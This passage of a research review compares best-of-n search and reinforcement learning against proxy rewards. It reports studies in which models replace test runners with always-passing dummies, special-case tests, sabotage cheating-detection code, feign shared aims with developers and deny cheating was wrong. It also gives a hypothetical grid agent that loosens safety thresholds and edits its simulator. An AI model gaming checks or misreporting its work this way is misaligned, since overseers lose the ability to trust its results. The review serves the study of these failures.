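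RLOO's rewards also varied slightly less from answer to answer than RAFT's. According to the paper, this matters in safety applications, where a single low-reward answer can do harm. But the rewards are the reward model's own scores, so a harmful answer that scores well would not show up as variation. Measuring variation is therefore only a partial check on the worst cases.

Search and training also differ in how much they gain from a better proxy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that larger reward models improved trained policies, but by much less than they improved the answers picked by best-of-n. This may be because a larger reward model is better mainly at judging the details of particular answers. Best-of-n can use that ability on every question, while a trained policy benefits only from what carries over to new prompts. If so, improving a reward model would help best-of-n more than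 training. Alternatively, the training runs may have used the reward less efficiently, in which case the result would be weak evidence about amortization in general.

### Image models trained and searched against one reward

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the two methods using the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version of it that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The training reward came from a program that detects the objects in an image and checks their number, colour and position against the prompt. Bhatnagar used 258 new prompts about objects the program can detect, such as five of one object or three objects in three colours.

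| Method | Correct images |
|---|---|
| Original model, one image | 27.2% |
| Original model, best of 16 by the training reward | 43.2% |
| Original model, best of 16 by a general vision-language model | 46.0% |
| Trained model, one image | 54.6% |
| Original model, best of 16 by a perfect picker | 67.0% |

The second and fourth rows compare search and training on the same proxy reward, and training's accuracy is 11 points higher. The last row shows that for two thirds of the prompts, at least one of the 16 images search chose from was correct, but the reward often scored a wrong one higher.

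The size of this lead is uncertain because Bhatnagar counted an image as correct if two automatic judges accepted it, and one of them was a detector much like the training reward. To check the judges, Bhatnagar had people label images in a related comparison, in which the vision-language model picked the best of 16 images for each of the 398 test prompts. Search was 5.5 points behind training by the human labels, 10.8 points behind by the detector, and half a point ahead by the other judge, a vision-language model.

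Each automatic judge favoured the method that had used a similar scorer. The detector accepted 90 percent of the trained model's correct images but only 79 percent of the correct images that search had found. The vision-language judge accepted 35 percent of the wrong images that search had picked, but only 19 percent of the trained model's. A similar vision-language model had already chosen each of search's wrong images over 15 others, so they tended to be wrong in ways that such models overlook. The same problem could affect any experiment that uses a gold reward, including the one by Gao and colleagues, if the gold model shares more errors with one method than with the other.

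Most of the trained model's lead came from prompts about position, such as one object to the left of another. On these, a person looking through eight of the original model's images found a correct one for 52 percent of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92 percent. On all other prompts, three images from the original model were enough to match one from the trained model. Training had taught the model to arrange objects, which selecting among existing images could not do. Comparing final quality therefore does not separate how much a method exploits the proxy from how much it can improve the available outputs.

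When the proxy is accurate, search needs few samples to match training. Bhatnagar also tested a model trained to write requested text inside images. A text-reading program provided the training reward and was also used to pick the best image from the original model. Picking the best of about six images was enough to match the trained model, according to the vision-language judge. People did not check these images.

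In Bhatnagar's figures, best of 16 took 28.7 seconds of computing per prompt, compared with 1.75 seconds for one image from the trained model. At that rate, the time saved offsets each 1,000 hours of training on a graphics processor after about 134,000 prompts. This model took about 2,000 hours to train.

### Value estimates in control tasks

In control tasks, the proxy is often a value estimate, a network's prediction of how much reward will follow from an action. The true objective is the reward the system actually earns.

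In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move, using two kinds of policy. The direct policy network computed an action distribution from the current state in one step, so "direct" in this paper means fully amortized. The iterative policy improved its output over five rounds, as in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, with the value estimate as its objective. Both had the same network architecture apart from their inputs and outputs, and the iterative policy was the stronger optimizer.

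Each system kept two value networks and lowered its estimate where they disagreed:

estimate = mean − β × standard deviation.

If the two networks predict 10 and 14, their mean is 12 and their standard deviation is 2, so the estimate is 10 at β = 1 and 7 at β = 2.5. At the usual setting of β = 1, the iterative policy's value estimates were further above the actual returns than the direct network's. Marino and colleagues explain that a more flexible optimizer is better at finding actions whose value is uncertain and overestimated. When they raised β to 2.5, or 1.5 on one task, the iterative policy matched or beat the direct network on every task. Raising β did not help the direct network.

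This is good evidence that optimizing harder for the case at hand can exploit a proxy more, and that a stronger penalty can offset this. But the proxies were not identical. Each policy collected its own data, and each system trained its value networks partly on those networks' own earlier estimates, so an error that a policy exploited could make later estimates worse. Marino and colleagues found that the remaining amortization gaps had little effect on how well the trained robots performed. The more precise optimization helped mainly during training, by changing which actions the robots tried.

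Offline reinforcement learning comes closer to a fair test. The policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot collect new data. After training a value network, researchers can use it to train a policy. Alternatively, they can train a second network to imitate the recorded actions, sample several actions from it, and take the one with the highest estimated value. This second method is best-of-n with a value network in place of the reward model.

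In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared these methods using a set-up where the policy did not affect the value network. The trained policy in this table was trained by gradient ascent on the value estimate, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

| Task (method for learning values) | Trained policy | Best of several proposals |
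|---|---|---|
| Large maze with varying goals (IQL) | 58 | 58 |
| Large maze with varying goals (CRL) | 58 | 51 |
| Large maze (IQL) | 17 | 24 |
| Running cheetah (IQL) | 101 | 77 |
| Running cheetah (SARSA) | 131 | 89 |
| Hopping robot (IQL) | 52 | 43 |

The scores measure actual performance, so a policy that exploited the value network would score badly. Training usually did as well as sampling or better, and it did much better on the cheetah-running task. Park and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately for each task, which gave the penalty a good chance of working.

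*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on 30 tasks in which simulated robots had to reach goals. With one common way of learning values, the trained policy succeeded 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for choosing among an imitator's proposals. Choosing among proposals also did better with two other ways of learning values.

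They also looked for signs of exploitation. They used an imitation policy to mark out the region where about 95 percent of ordinary actions should fall. The imitation policy left this region 6.8 percent of the time. Two policies trained with a value network left it 31.3 and 16.8 percent of the time, and the value networks tended to score actions outside the region higher than those inside. The trained policies had drifted towards actions that scored well but were rare in the data. Unusual actions are not always bad, so this does not prove that the drift caused the lower success rates.

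The two studies used different tasks and trained their policies differently. Park and colleagues found that the choice of training method often mattered more than the choice of value network. One popular method, which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high estimates, did clearly worse than the one in the table on many tasks. Whether search or training does better can therefore depend on the training method. Lin and colleagues found that the strength of one common safeguard, a penalty on high estimates for unfamiliar actions, was hard to set. The penalty strength that kept the policy closest to the data did not give the most successes.

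*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) covers an intermediate case, in which robots repeatedly collect a batch of new data and learn from it. Choosing among proposals worked much better than training a policy on the value estimates. According to the paper, training gets a richer signal from the value network, but this signal becomes harmful when new and varied data shift the distribution of actions.

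## The argument that trained policies exploit proxies less

One four-step argument for preferring training to search is about what happens as systems gain more computing power than any of these experiments used.

1. A trained policy does not consult the proxy when it acts.
2. Its behaviour stays near what training rewarded or demonstrated.
3. Extreme exploits lie far from that behaviour.
4. Extra computing power at inference time therefore doesn't drive the policy towards them, as it does a searcher.

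The argument combines claims by several writers, but the largest part comes from Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Millidge argues that a planner with enough computing power can behave very differently from how it has before, because little except the size of the search tree limits it. An amortized system's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation depends on how its network generalizes, and will probably stay close to its past behaviour. Millidge concludes that amortized systems are likely to be much safer overall. Sudden jumps in ability should be rarer, and developers could in theory work out before release how such a system will behave in new situations. If dangerous behaviour is improbable in the data, more computing power should make the system safer, because the system will model the data better. Developers can also choose the data, which might give the system a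 rough sense of human values that nobody could write down as a reward function.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, supports the first step by arguing that a system trained with reward need not aim at reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the rubbish going in. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because training has strengthened its responses to rubbish and bins, but not any thought about the button.

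In later essays, Turner argued against building systems that aim at high evaluations of their own plans. One essay compares a child who cares about being judged hard-working by their mother, and so has a reason to fool her, with a child who cares about working hard. The second child can still be fooled, but isn't looking for ways to fool anyone. Turner objects to making evaluations a system's aim while it runs, and explicitly exempts evaluations that developers use as rewards in training. This distinction is close to the one between searching against a reward model and training against one, although best-of-n sampling favours overrated answers without aiming to fool anybody.

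Abram Demski reached a related view by distinguishing selection from control. A selection process uses an explicit score, which we can compare with what its designer wanted. A controller such as a missile may contain no score, and any goal we attribute to it is our own interpretation. Demski tentatively suggested that Goodhart's law applies properly only to selection, except perhaps in its causal form, but soon weakened this to the claim that applying it to controllers is more complicated. David Manheim, co-author of the four-part classification, had proposed the narrower view that regressional and extremal failures are the greater danger in selection, and causal failures in control, where a system can't undo its actions.

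### What it means not to consult the proxy

One objection is that the proxy shaped the policy's weights. A chatbot is a controller when it talks to customers, but its training compared scores at every update, so Goodhart's law would apply to the training even on Demski's original suggestion.

A proxy shapes a trained policy during training, but the policy doesn't use the proxy when it answers. If a company using best-of-100 sampling replaces its reward model, customers may get different answers immediately, whereas a trained policy will give the same answers until the company trains it again. The old reward model could influence that policy only through answers the policy wrote in training, so any mistakes it would have made on other answers had no direct effect. A search method such as best-of-100 sampling is exposed to those mistakes whenever such an answer turns up.

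The same independence is a disadvantage when the company corrects an error in the reward model. Sampling improves at once, but the trained chatbot keeps the bad behavior it learned.

How well the first step holds also depends on the training method. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in favour of actions that earned reward. GRPO is one of them. In Q-learning, another common method, the system takes the action with the highest estimate from its own value network. It therefore uses a learned approximation of the reward when it acts and can exploit that approximation's errors.

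A policy might also learn to approximate the proxy without anyone designing it to. A chatbot trained on many texts about how companies train chatbots may be able to predict what a grader will like. If it chooses its words using that prediction, the argument's first step is true only in a technical sense, because the chatbot uses an approximation of the proxy instead of the proxy itself.

### How near is near?

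The second step needs to specify what the policy stays near. If the reference point is the original chatbot, the experiments are evidence against the claim, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from it than best-of-n did. The claim must instead be that the policy stays near the behaviour that training rewarded. That is reassuring if the policy learned by copying human demonstrations, but a policy trained on a score may have gradually moved to behaviour that no person ever demonstrated.

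One reader of Millidge's post objected that describing a network as a model of some distribution doesn't make it more benign, because "Everything can be phrased as distribution modelling!" If we had a dataset showing exactly how a superintelligent system should solve the alignment problem, a network could copy it. The reader thought that talking about data quality moves the difficulty without reducing it.

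Another reader replied that Millidge's description does rule some things out. In Millidge's example, someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves alignment. The model learned from text written by 2022, so a perfect model of that text would produce what people in 2022 might have guessed the book would say. The description therefore rules out much more for a system trained to predict existing text than for one trained on a score, which learns from answers it wrote itself.

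Millidge also hopes that developers can predict behaviour in new situations by relying on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a network's size, its training data and its prediction error. A third reader pointed out that these laws describe performance on data similar to the training data, so they give this hope less support than it first appears. Errors on unfamiliar data will probably shrink as networks grow, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody can list every kind of unfamiliar data. For example, customers will ask the company's chatbot strange questions that its staff didn't think to test.

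#### Goal misgeneralization

A policy can fail because it stays close to what training rewarded. In goal misgeneralization, a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example is a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right end.

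People often cite CoinRun, correctly, as evidence against the view that trained policies are safe. But it does not contradict the narrower claim that trained policies exploit proxies less, because the trained agent did not exploit a proxy. The reward for reaching the coin was a good measure of what the designers wanted, and a planner searching for the highest reward would have fetched the coin. The trained agent did poorly on both the proxy and the true objective.

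A trained policy can even do better because it fails to pursue the proxy. Suppose a reward model gives its top score to a three-thousand-word answer. A chatbot that wrote only shorter answers in training may have learned to be thorough without learning to write three thousand words. A search would return the three-thousand-word answer as soon as it appeared among the candidates.

Turner relies on the same mechanism. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it, as in the maze where every door was red. Training gives no special advantage to an agent that cares about the reward itself, so the agent is less likely to seek reward for its own sake and more likely to end up with some other aim that nobody chose.

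### Rare exploits and harmful exploits

Neither training nor best-of-n would find some exploits, such as the string that Kwa and colleagues found with gradients, but best-of-n is more likely to find less unusual ones. Suppose the chatbot writes an exploit once in 10 million answers, and the reward model always gives it the top score. A training run of 160,000 answers has only a 1.6 percent chance of including it, unless earlier updates have made it more common, and a single encounter would hardly change the policy. If a million customers then each ask a question, the trained chatbot will probably give the exploit to none of them, while best-of-100 sampling will give it to about ten. Best-of-n keeps using the reward model to score new answers for as long as the service runs, so it has many more chances to find a rare mistake.

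But a common exploit can still be harmful. A confident tone is part of ordinary writing, and a confident false answer about medicine could do a lot of damage. The third step is therefore much more plausible if "extreme" means improbable than if it means dangerous. A policy that stays close to rewarded behaviour also keeps any exploit that behaviour already contains.

A reader of Millidge's post extended this objection. Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning usually use extra computing power to gather more experience. With unlimited experience, the training data would include every harmful solution that a planner could find, unless the agent's exploration method avoided them, and the policy would learn to reproduce those solutions. Removing them from the data might take as much effort as removing them from a planner's search.

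A possible answer from Turner's essay is that real training never comes close to that limit. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy for its reward function. In Turner's example, an extremely rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, and given enough updates, the algorithm would make a person travel to get it. But the guarantee requires trying everything, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. The company's chatbot doesn't meet this requirement either, since it writes only a tiny fraction of all possible answers during training.

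This answer works for exploits that are hard to stumble upon, but not for those that training can reach through small changes that each earn a slightly higher score. A critic of Turner's essays on plan evaluation made a similar point about people, who typically consider two or three plans instead of searching through all of them. Considering so few plans is not safe in itself, because safety also depends on what produced them. If they came from training against a flawed proxy, they may all share its flaws.

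### Where more computing power leads

The fourth step is almost trivially true of a network that answers in a single pass, because it performs a fixed number of calculations and can't use extra computing power. The company can generate more answers with it, but without a scorer to choose between them, each is another draw from the same distribution.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, discussed the effect of computing power used for training in an exchange with Turner. He agreed that policies trained by reinforcement learning probably aren't pure optimizers of anything. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than a policy of trying to do the task. He therefore expected gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, to favour the first policy over time.

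On this view, anyone who expects training to produce the second policy is assuming that gradient descent will miss a better-scoring alternative. Christiano accepted that developers might deliberately use such weaknesses in gradient descent, and said this was a major topic among alignment researchers at AI companies, but Turner had not identified a specific weakness that would work. By the same reasoning, one might have expected GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn only statistical associations between words, because at the start of training it had no thoughts about their meanings for gradient descent to strengthen.

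The disagreement depends largely on whether the reward and the task ever conflict during training. If they never do, a policy that optimizes for the reward scores the same as one that optimizes for doing the task, and Turner is right that nothing favours the first. Christiano thought that they would nearly always conflict somewhere, unless developers took extraordinary care over the rewards. Suppose the company's reward model gives a worse answer the higher score on 2 percent of training prompts. A chatbot that learns which answers the reward model scores highly, and gives those, will outscore one that tries to give the best answer on those prompts and match it on the rest. The advantage is small, but training reinforces it on every pass through the data.

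Turner replied that an agent influences which experiences it learns from. For example, an agent trained to seek raspberries, each worth one point, might be placed in a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands how training will change it, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, which would collect fewer raspberries. It therefore avoids the blueberry, so it never earns the 100 points that would have reinforced blueberry-seeking.

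Another participant found this combination of abilities bizarre. They argued that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can surely predict the reward too, and that a sensible planner would go and get the blueberry. They offered to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans using a learned model of its environment, would get it. Nobody in the exchange reported running the test.

Even if Turner is right about blueberries, the reply does little to support the fourth step. An agent that protects its goals by predicting the results of its actions is planning, and the argument is meant to be about policies that don't plan. The company's chatbot isn't known to steer its own training, so Christiano's simpler account seems to fit it better. On that account, more training will tend to find higher-scoring behaviour where it is within reach.

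Turner's best counterevidence is that selecting for something doesn't always produce a creature that wants it. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim in life. Christiano answered that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. The example does show that we can't infer from selection alone that a policy will aim at its reward, but it doesn't show how often one will.

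In the 2022 essay, Turner assumed that a policy early in reinforcement learning would have few thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In a 2025 addition to the version on Turner's website, Turner conceded that language models may already have such thoughts from the text they learned from, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. Turner now considers the question empirical. In the same version, Turner also drops the original claim that reward is not an optimization target at all, and claims only that reward does not automatically describe what the trained system values.

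### Is the protection only a lack of skill?

A chatbot that is safe only because it lacks the skill to find exploits would stop being safe as it improved. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical account of why skill might be what makes a proxy dangerous. They study agents with a fixed consequentialist objective, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

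Marklund and colleagues begin by comparing two robots. One has random weights, so it just falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen reward function. It would rearrange the world into whatever state scored highest, and nearly all such states would be terrible for people. They set the threshold for catastrophe somewhere between the value of the best policy that uses no information and the value of the best result from maximizing an arbitrary reward.

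In this model, simple or random behaviour is safe by assumption. That is reasonable for a robot that can barely stand, but less reasonable for a system that already controls dangerous machinery.

Their main theorem is about an agent that knows its environment fully and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Its expected true reward can stay above the line only if

information in the proxy about the true objective ≥ D / p.

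For each outcome, a capable agent has some chance of being able to bring it about if it tries, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. Here p is the highest of these average chances. D is a KL divergence that compares the safety line with the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward, after a small allowance for variation in that value. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

Dividing by p accounts for how far the agent goes down the proxy's ranking before it reaches an outcome it can achieve. If it can achieve only one in a million outcomes, roughly the first million outcomes in the ranking need to be safe.

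Suppose rewards run up to 1, the safety line is at 0.5 and the comparison value is 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designer wants. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the company would need more than 2 million comparisons, or more than 2 billion if p is one in a billion.

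Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic coding agent would require much more information, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. They assume that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. That seems too high, because the theorem requires only enough information to pick out some safe outcome, and many outcomes may be safe. If one outcome in a million were safe, 20 bits would be enough to identify one. The total could still be far more than any company can supply, depending mainly on p, which they do not measure.

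The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Reward models are useful only because this assumption is false. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but learning that value reveals nothing about other groups. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help very little, since similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. How much the result matters in practice depends on how far real human preferences generalize, which is still an open question.

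One illustration of the danger is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts something down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would have struggled to get any change to the code accepted.

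A third theorem concerns weaker optimization. The agent starts from the best policies that use no information and favours those with a higher expected proxy reward, using the same formula as soft best-of-n, where λ again sets the strength of the optimization. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some value of λ do better than not optimizing, as long as some of the starting policies can turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that λ.

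#### What this means for trained policies

This model does not distinguish search from training. The agent in the main theorem has the policy that maximizes the proxy, whether it got that policy by planning or by very long training. In practice, training differs from unlimited search because developers stop it early, penalize large departures from the starting policy and use networks of limited capacity. Marklund and colleagues treat early stopping and the penalty as ways to limit what an agent learns about its environment, and therefore its capability.

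The paper leaves the case that matters most here for future work. Companies often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop the training early and release the system with fixed weights. Such a system isn't explicitly optimizing an outcome-based objective when people use it, but it might act as though it were. The paper has no theorem about when such a system is safe.

The theorem does raise a difficulty for Turner's position. A capable robot that aims to get rubbish into bins and is indifferent to reward still has a fixed objective about outcomes. If nearly any such objective is dangerous when a capable agent pursues it, this one probably is too, even though the robot learned it by accident. Although the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, the worry still applies. The theorem assumes that the objective contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's wishes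 imply, whereas a goal learned in an environment could contain more.

A policy that copies demonstrations is less prone to exploiting proxies. Marklund and colleagues call an objective deontological if it evaluates actions directly, and their example is imitation. Like the chess network that copied Stockfish, an imitator can be very skilled without searching for outcomes that score well. But because its skill comes from the demonstrations, it can produce neither unheard-of exploits nor Millidge's textbook from 2100. Outcome-based objectives are attractive largely because they can reward a system for doing what nobody knows how to do, such as curing a disease.

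Trained policies are therefore less prone to exploiting proxies largely because their skill is limited to the kinds of behaviour that people demonstrated or that training tried and rewarded. A policy can still be excellent within that range. Developers who want behaviour outside it have to extend the range, usually by optimizing harder against some measure of success, and the protection weakens as they do.

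### When the argument holds

The argument holds if the policy answers in a single pass, the problems are similar to those it was trained on, exploits were rare in the behaviour that training rewarded, and the policy has not learned to aim at the score. A chatbot trained mainly on good demonstrations, with a short stage of reinforcement learning afterwards, could meet all four conditions, but an agent trained for months to maximize a measure of success probably would not.

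The company can check some of this. It knows whether its chatbot answers in one pass, and it can compare customers' questions with its training prompts. It can pay people to read rewarded answers and look for exploits, although they will miss any that also fool people. It is harder to find out whether the chatbot aims at the score, because a chatbot that does and one that doesn't will behave alike wherever the score is accurate. The company would need questions on which it knows the reward model scores the worse answer higher, and would have to keep them out of training.

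Even when every condition holds, trained policies have an advantage over search mostly when exploits are rare, because a policy that has learned a shared error can reproduce it without any further evaluation.

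## The argument that trained policies exploit proxies as much, but less visibly

The opposite argument is that trained policies exploit a proxy about as much as search does, but people find the exploits harder to notice, trace and undo. For example, a chatbot that learned a confident tone from a reward model's mistakes sounds the same as one that learned it elsewhere. Experiments that compare the two methods disagree about whether they exploit proxies equally. The claim about visibility combines several claims that researchers can test separately. Search leaves candidates, scores and a setting that the company can lower, while a policy leaves only its answer. A learned exploit also persists after the proxy is gone, can spread to tasks where it never earned a reward, and can come from training data that look normal.

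### What the company can inspect

Suppose a customer complains about a confident but false answer to a medical question. If the company used best-of-100 sampling and kept its records, staff can read the other 99 answers and their scores. If many of these were correct but scored lower, the reward model would be mainly at fault, and staff could sample fewer answers or just send the first one. With a trained chatbot, staff have only the false answer, which could come from missing knowledge, a tendency that training rewarded, or an unlucky draw. Asking the question another 99 times would show whether it was an unlucky draw, but it wouldn't distinguish between the other two causes.

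Training records may not distinguish exploits from correct answers either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers reinforcement learning in which a program, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer. It supposes that the company records everything, including the policy's weights and gradients throughout the run. If the verifier accepted 1,000 answers, the run would go the same way whether all of them were correct or 300 were exploits, because training responds only to the verdicts. The record would also be the same, so a monitoring program that uses only the record must reach the same conclusion in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

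This result assumes that nobody has other information about which answers are correct, but a doctor who reads the accepted answers does. The same limit applies to search, since a hundred answers and their scores don't show which answer is true unless somebody can judge them. Search makes the answers easier to judge by supplying alternatives for the same question.

Rising reward during training is weak evidence that a model is getting better at its task. In one experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answered questions about charts and earned reward only for using the right format. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. When the reward also depended on the answer itself, accuracy rose more than four times as much per unit of added reward as it did with the format-only reward.

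Simple checks on the output can miss an exploit too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model that had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. One flawed verifier checked whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so the model learned to cite eight features when three were enough. Its explanations were still of unremarkable length, so a word count would not have revealed the padding.

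Policies that work as agents leave more evidence because they write out their reasoning and take actions before producing a result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses a language model to search these records for cheating. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Models also differ in how clearly their reasoning reveals cheating. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on programming tasks with loopholes. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, while Kimi K2.5 never announced that it would.

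Asking a model afterwards is not a reliable check. The Institute found that five leading models all cheated in its cybersecurity tests. When asked about it, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### When the proxy is gone

Staff can turn off best-of-n sampling by setting n to 1, but a trained policy keeps its exploits even after the reward model stops running. The company can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but it then loses the useful skills that training added. Lowering n also gives up some useful selection, though staff can do it for a single kind of question and reverse it the same day.

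How often learned exploits appear in later use is an empirical question. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent can protect its rating by not sending the rating link to angry customers.

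They ran four pairs of open models through these settings. The second model in each pair was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after thinking in writing. In every pair, the second model exploited the settings more often, by 32 to 170 percent, so an exploit rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13 and 27 percent. Rates rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding problems.

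Part of the increase may come from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models struggled to make progress in some of the harder settings, so they could not have cheated there even if they tended to. The pair with the smallest increase is also unusual because its first model had already learned to copy reasoning written by two other models, both trained with reinforcement learning, and may have picked up some of their behavior.

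A cleaner test would change only whether cheating earns reward. *Steering RL Training* uses this design, comparing models trained in an environment with a loophole to a baseline trained without the loophole. Any extra exploitation in the first group comes from the loophole and not from reinforcement learning in general.

Some learned exploits appear only when the input suggests that the output will be scored. Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated often on programming tasks, but showed almost no bad behaviour in tests where the way to earn reward was neither stated nor possible to infer. Unlike a padded writing style, which would probably turn up in every conversation, a habit of gaming tests may appear only in situations that look like tests. The company could therefore remove the reward model, see no cheating in ordinary chat and wrongly conclude that the habit had gone.

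Instructions can partly replace the missing off switch. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling a model not to exploit particular features of a task, or letting it give up, reduced exploitation substantially but did not end it. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded ban on cheating partway through training, cheating dropped for a while and then returned, because training still rewarded it.

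### Spread to tasks that never rewarded it

Best-of-n can exploit a reward model on a new kind of question only if the reward model makes a mistake there, whereas a trained policy can keep using an exploit it learned in training on tasks with a different scorer or none.

The simplest demonstrations train a model to copy exploits and then give it other tasks. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues wrote more than a thousand short conversations in which an assistant games the grading of its work. The tasks were harmless, and many had nothing to do with computers. Models trained on these conversations, including GPT-4.1, also gamed the grading on unfamiliar tasks, some of which were more realistic and more serious. Some of the models, but not all, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading.

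Later work tested whether learned exploitation generalizes to more harmful exploits and to new kinds of exploit. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* uses 8,993 tasks that differ in how much harm an exploit would do. People who checked the tasks found that 88 percent of those with a possible exploit worked as intended. After a model was trained to exploit the minor ones, it successfully exploited the serious ones much more often. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, some of which the researchers kept out of training. After training, GPT-OSS models used the unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

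These models copied exploits that somebody had chosen. Reinforcement learning is closer to what the chatbot company does, because the model finds the exploits itself and keeps the ones that increase its reward.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a model about possible exploits, mainly through synthetic documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and sabotage work, although training had rewarded none of this. In one test, it tried 12 percent of the time to sabotage code meant to detect cheating.

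When the researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a company that tested only conversations would have thought the problem solved. Three measures worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic again found in August 2026 that cheating learned in training generalised to more serious misbehaviour.

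Attempts to reproduce the 2025 result with open models have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS models of several sizes on programming contests with planted exploits. The models reliably learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the average rate of misbehaviour reached only about 4 to 12 percent in the best cases, varied widely between runs and came mostly from two of the tests.

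Yudelson and Ivanov found even less evidence of wider misbehaviour. They did not tell their models about any exploits, and they used more varied environments in which no single trick was supposed to work everywhere. Both models still found one that did, which was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. On Anthropic's six tests for wider misbehaviour, both models scored close to zero, about the same as before training.

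Cheating did spread to new tasks, though unevenly. In one, the model had to speed up some calculations. The researchers expected it to use more processors than allowed, but it did the calculations before the timer started instead. In a maze task, the model could have found a file that revealed how to game the reward, but it seldom looked. Yudelson and Ivanov think that training gave the models a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, but not a general drive to seek reward.

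Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they did when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to copy insecure code. Their result may differ from Anthropic's because the synthetic documents in the earlier study taught the model to see cheating as part of a malicious character. The training in the later study may also have been too short, or too limited to software, for the cheating to spread further.

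The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that exploits also increase on tasks outside training, which the argument about proxies depends on. All these studies found some increase. A company whose chatbot learned to game programming tests should expect the same behaviour on other programming tasks, but it has less reason to expect sabotage.

### Exploits from data that look normal

The company might try to prevent this by removing every exploit from its training data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested whether that is enough. Each prompt asked for a short program and included a few tests, at least one of which expected a wrong output. A program could pass every test only by treating any such case specially, which counted as an exploit.

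The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it special-cased them 28 percent of the time. They then drew ten answers to each problem and kept only the honest ones, using a language model as a judge and reading many of the answers themselves. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 remaining answers, with the instruction about passing tests deleted from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the model exploited the tests significantly more often than before training. When they left the instruction in during training, it exploited them less.

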